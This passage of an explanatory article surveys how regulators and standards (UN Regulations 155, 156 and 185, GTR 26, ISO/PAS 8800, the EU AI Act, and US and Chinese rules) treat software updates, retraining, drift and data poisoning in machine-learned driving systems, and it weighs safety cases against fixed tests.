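Before release, the manufacturer also has to verify that the new element hasn't affected any unchanged ones. Nouri and colleagues say this is particularly hard for features that use machine learning, partly because engineers can't easily quantify the gap between a simulation and the real car. After that, someone has to update the safety argument, which companies often write as ordinary prose, with the evidence spread over many software tools. This makes it hard to find every claim that an update affects.

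The eight people interviewed included a product owner, a verification engineer and a function developer. The researchers found them through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common each obstacle is. Robotaxi companies without decades of established procedures may also work differently. Nouri and colleagues conclude that the obstacles all involve intellectual work that people must do for every change, and they recommend automating that work where possible.

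## What do regulators and standards require?

Europe and Japan use a system called type approval, in which a carmaker needs a public authority's approval before it sells a new type of vehicle, and some later software updates need approval too. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes if it finds a defect. The same update to a model's weights may therefore need official approval in Europe or Japan but not in the United States.

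Most of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries in its 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals under UN Regulations. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, whose members adopt Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) and then write them into national law. The table lists the main texts that affect an update to a driving model.

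| Text | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Passed by WP.29, not yet in force |
| GTR 26 | Automated driving systems | Passed by WP.29, needs national laws |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Voluntary |
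| EU AI Act | AI in general | Reaches vehicles only indirectly |
| GB 44721 | Automated driving systems in China | Applies to new types from July 2027 |

### Security before release

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for manufacturers as well as their vehicles. A manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling the risk of attack throughout a vehicle's life. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Without the certificate, the manufacturer can't get a new vehicle type approved. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

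An annex lists example threats and countermeasures. One threat is that someone manipulates the software before it enters a correctly working update process. This fits a poisoned model, but the listed countermeasure is a secure update procedure, which would still deliver the poisoned model. The list dates from 2020 and doesn't mention training data. The general duty to assess risks is wider than the list, so an auditor could still ask who labelled the training recordings and how the company checks the labels.

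### When does a changed model need new approval?

UN Regulation 156 requires a software update management system, which an authority also audits. A presentation by Serafino Abate outlines how this works with type approval. For a retrained perception network, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer identifies the cars that will receive the network and checks that it is compatible with their hardware and other software.
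2. It determines whether the update affects anything that an approval covers, including whether the earlier test results still apply.
3. If so, it goes to the approval authority, which can accept the change on the basis of documents or demand new tests.
4. If the change leads to an extended or new approval, the software gets a new identification number.
5. The manufacturer sends out the update and informs the cars' users. If the installation fails, the car must return to the old version or a safe state.

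An update to the music player can skip steps 3 and 4. A retrained driving network is harder to classify. Test results apply to one set of weights, so a strict reading of step 2 would send every retrained network to the authority. In 2022 the carmakers' association OICA accepted something close to this, agreeing that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval before deployment. The agreement is recorded in *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects WP.29 papers.

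WP.29's 2024 guidance is looser, because it requires renewed certification only if an update "significantly" modifies a certified function. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does, and could easily be wrong if a new perception network does well on its own task but ruins the car's driving, as in Li and colleagues' stitching experiment.

The identification number changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number may run models with different weights. However, the manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions covered by each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An investigator who asked which cars had a faulty version, as NHTSA asked Waymo, could get the answer from that register.

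Type approval was designed for new vehicles, which complicates updates to cars already on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2026 proposal would amend 13 UN Regulations so that a manufacturer could get separate approvals for the software in registered and new vehicles without repeating tests.

The Dutch approval authority, RDW, has said that driver assistance built on end-to-end learned models may not meet every requirement of UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology, which at first apply only in the country that grants them. RDW's plan for these exemptions includes continued monitoring and an assessment of how software updates affect the exemption.

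### The new rules on automated driving

WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 on June 24, 2026. The legal notice for Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026) is dated July 30 and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's members object, the regulation will enter into force around January 30, 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

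GTR 26 has no common starting date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of a GTR into its national rules. A country that decides it can't must notify WP.29 in writing and give the reason.

Both texts place four main duties on the manufacturer:

- **Safety management.** It needs an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the automated driving system.
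- **Credible testing.** It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulator is accurate enough for the conclusions it draws.
- **Safety case.** It must document one and submit it for review.
- **In-service monitoring.** It must track how the vehicles perform after deployment and report certain events.

The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. The EU has had comparable rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission required a safety management system and an automated driving system that poses no unreasonable risk over its lifetime.

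A system must be as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may do so under the GTR, depending on the country. Neither the regulation nor the GTR sets a numerical pass mark. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single "bright-line performance metric".

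A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to explain how they define a careful driver. They could, for instance, compare crash rates with those of a reference group of drivers or check whether the car behaves as a careful driver would. The proposal does not presume that any method is best, so two companies could set themselves quite different standards.

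Comparison with a human driver is also a poor way to find updates that make the software less safe. Suppose a careful driver would have one injury crash per million miles, the old software has 0.2 and the new software has 0.6. The update has tripled the crash rate, but the new version still passes. A good safety management system should compare each new version with the previous one, as Waymo's release review does, but the human benchmark alone does not require this.

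#### What the negotiators left for later

Updates and learned components are among the main topics still to be settled. The topics GlobalAutoRegs lists for a second phase of work include "system updates and thresholds", "software parameter adaptation" and "end-to-end AI ADS" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Japan has proposed that the group start by discussing the problems specific to end-to-end models and draft amendments only afterwards. It is concerned that investigators can't easily see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce the decision or find the cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a first set of drafts is due by January 2028 and the final set by January 2029, by which time Tesla and Waymo will probably have replaced their models many times.

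In October 2026, the European Commission proposed further changes to safety management and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and an explicit link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. The second change matters for model drift. If nobody sends an update, nothing triggers the process in Regulation 156, and the approval continues even if road conditions have changed since it was granted. Any review would then have to start from monitoring results.

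The Commission also wants leading indicators, such as counts of near misses. It presented a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883 (guessing scores 0.5), and time to collision scored 0.832. Both indicators did well on human driving, but they need testing on automated vehicles because Waymo's cars have a different ratio of minor to serious crashes than human drivers do. It is also easier to distinguish a crash from normal driving than to distinguish a slightly worse software version from a better one.

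The UK has asked whether a supplier could get approval for an automated driving system separately from the car. Separate approval would avoid repeating the assessment for every model of car and could bring in independent audits. The UK also lists drawbacks, including unclear legal responsibility and suppliers that withhold information. Withheld information would also make it harder to investigate a poisoned model.

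### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The UN rules mostly set out what a manufacturer must demonstrate, and engineers use technical standards to work out how. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera network that can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI.

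The standard treats a dataset much like a safety-related component, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Suppose a developer specifies that the training set must contain 5,000 pedestrians on rainy nights. To verify the dataset, the developer compares it with that specification and might find only 200. To validate it, the developer checks whether the specification suits the operating domain, and might find that it omits electric scooter riders. Maintenance continues after release, so the developer has to reconsider the dataset if scooters become more common.

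Developers also have to consider whether the data are accurate, representative, up to date and traceable to their source. These properties help against accidental labelling errors and drift, and traceability helps after someone discovers poisoning. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. If a company has separate safety and security teams, neither might take responsibility for poisoned training data, since the safety team may regard it as an attack and the security team may regard a dataset as engineering material.

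For cars on the road, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a monitoring plan, an assessment of new risks found in the field, and renewed internal safety approval before a changed model is released. It lets the developer decide how large a shift in brightness, or how many missed pedestrians, should lead to a new model. The standard is voluntary, but a carmaker can require it in a supplier's contract or cite it as evidence in a safety case.

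### The UN group on AI

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the UK and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in March 2025 partly because approval authorities lacked "a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop machine-learning systems. The group collects good practice and advises WP.29. The EU insisted that the group's conclusions should not rule out binding requirements later.

In April 2026, the group produced a catalogue of 23 risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the catalogue covers five stages, from specifying the AI's task to monitoring it in use. It includes data poisoning, concept drift and distribution shift (a general term for the changes in data that cause model drift). For each risk, it refers to standards and other frameworks that might help, such as ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act. It doesn't estimate how likely the risks are.

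The members disagreed about what belonged on the list. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations submitted a version with 14 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK wanted to add six organisational risks, including poor management of changes and of AI suppliers. In June, Canada asked to include "regression or catastrophic forgetting", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada's request is important because a company could manage drift and poisoning perfectly and still release an update that makes its vehicles drive worse.

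GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed in June, adds risks that span a system's whole life, such as "process drift", in which a company's safety procedures gradually weaken. WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, and the formal document is due at its June 2027 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Because it will be a reference document, it won't by itself bind manufacturers.

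#### May a single car keep learning?

The UN discussions have consistently favoured freezing a model before approval. A recent draft for the AI group describes this as how regulated safety systems work. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, such systems do not train incrementally in the field, and "retraining results in a new system version" that needs new checks and an update under Regulation 156.

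For now, the case against letting cars learn individually is stronger, because every car's model would soon differ from the version the authority had approved, and nobody has shown how an authority could check so many versions. There is still a reasonable case for allowing it, since a car could adapt to a rebuilt junction or a worn sensor without waiting weeks for new weights.

A ban on training in the car would still leave it unclear whether some other changes are allowed, including changes to stored settings such as Tesla's list of speed-camera locations. The second-phase topic of "software parameter adaptation" presumably concerns such changes. At the 2023 discussion of the CLEPA and OICA paper, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union warned that map updates could make driving systems perform worse. A new map reaches every car at once, so in some ways it is more like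 a model update than a change to one car's stored settings is.

### How far does the EU's rule on poisoning reach?

The EU AI Act is one of the few laws that name data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. It also covers poisoned components pre-trained by someone else, such as an open-source vision network.

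A learned driving system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because a failure could injure people, but Article 15, which covers data poisoning, does not apply to it directly. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the one on vehicle type approval, from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend the vehicle laws to require the Commission to "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it writes new detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

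Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require carmakers to protect their training data until the European Commission adds such a duty to vehicle law. The Act sets no deadline for this, and the Commission must consider the Act's requirements but doesn't have to copy them. Until the Commission adds that duty, the closest binding one is the general duty in UN Regulation 155 to assess and control cybersecurity risks.

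### The United States and China

Manufacturers in the United States don't need government approval before sending a new driving model to customers' cars. Federal law requires them to certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, none of which tests how well a learned model drives in traffic. A manufacturer that determines a safety defect exists has five working days to report it to NHTSA. NHTSA can also open an investigation, demand records and order a recall. States have some power before release. California, for example, decides which companies may operate driverless cars on its roads.

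NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and monitoring after deployment. The public can comment until July 31, 2027. The United States supported GTR 26, but would still have to complete its own rule-making before the GTR bound manufacturers there.

Under rules that China's industry ministry introduced in 2022, carmakers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. An update that leaves regulated features such as safety and energy use unchanged needs only the filing. If it changes them, the carmaker must also submit evidence that the car still meets the requirements, and an update to automated driving functions needs the ministry's approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision and barred companies from using updates to conceal defects or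 avoid responsibility for them.

China published its new standard for automated driving, GB 44721, on July 30, 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation but are more detailed.

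Requiring approval before release can stop bad updates, but also delay good ones. If an authority had taken four weeks to approve Waymo's school-bus hotfix, and the cars had kept driving as before, they would have received about seven more citations. An authority probably would not have blocked the faulty August release, since the fault appeared only in a rare situation that Waymo's own review had missed. Prior approval therefore works best with a fast route for urgent fixes and a duty to restrict the cars while a fix is pending.

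The American approach has the opposite weakness, because it depends on somebody noticing a defect. This can work for hard braking, which drivers report within hours. It works less well for gradual drift, which may produce no single event to investigate, and offers almost no protection against a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered.

### Do the rules work in practice?

Regulation 185 relies heavily on monitoring after approval, but there is little established practice for it. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes CERTAIN, an EU-funded project on in-service monitoring, and states that safety assessment of vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational". The quotation refers to official assessment. Companies such as Waymo already monitor their own fleets, but authorities have no established way to check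 the companies' results.

Regular roadworthiness inspections can check whether the brakes work, but not whether a vehicle's planning software has become worse at handling junctions. With input from carmakers and approval authorities, CERTAIN is developing requirements for a system that would use real driving data throughout a vehicle's life.

Reporting rules also need clear definitions, because if two companies count "critical occurrences" differently, a regulator can't tell whose cars have become worse. The UK's list of problems in the new texts includes a logically inconsistent definition of that term, undefined units and conflicting categories of damage. In a separate paper, the UK identified requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement. These are mostly drafting errors that negotiators can correct.

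#### Safety cases or fixed tests?

WP.29 chose to rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark. This is sensible because automated driving systems have different sensors and operating domains, so a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi need different evidence. A fixed test also goes out of date, just as a training set does. If the scenarios are public, a developer can tune its model to them. Poh and colleagues found a similar effect in planners, which did better on streets they had trained on.

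A fixed test can also miss a fairly common fault. If a model fails 2% of the relevant situations and the authority tests 50 of them at random, the model passes all 50 with a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ = 36%

A safety case can draw on millions of simulated situations, and it can cover how the company prevents problems, such as by keeping false labels out of its training data. This prevention matters for backdoors because a driving test can't be relied on to reveal one if the testers don't know its trigger.

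The main argument for fixed tests is that they let an authority check a system independently of the company. The company writes its own safety case, chooses much of the evidence and knows the system far better than the reviewer does. Officials in different countries may also accept different arguments. With a fixed test, an authority can run the same scenarios itself, compare companies and repeat the test after every update. If a new version fails a scenario that the previous version passed, it has regressed in that scenario, even if the company claims otherwise in its safety case.

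The Netherlands' October 2026 proposal for an "AI management system" would move further from product tests. An authority would audit how a company handles data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, companies would not need AI-specific product tests or renewed approval for model updates. This would spare a company that releases a model every three weeks about 17 approvals a year. But a company can follow a sound process and still release a bad model, as Waymo's school-bus regression suggests.

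The two approaches can be combined. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft guidance for Regulation 185 already includes confirmatory tests, in which an authority checks some of the manufacturer's claims. An authority could keep a fixed set of basic scenarios, such as stopping for a school bus, and require each new version to pass them in simulation. It could also add scenarios the developer has not seen and rely on the safety case for everything else. These automated tests could take hours instead of weeks, but the authority would need its own simulator or a reliable way to check the manufacturer's.
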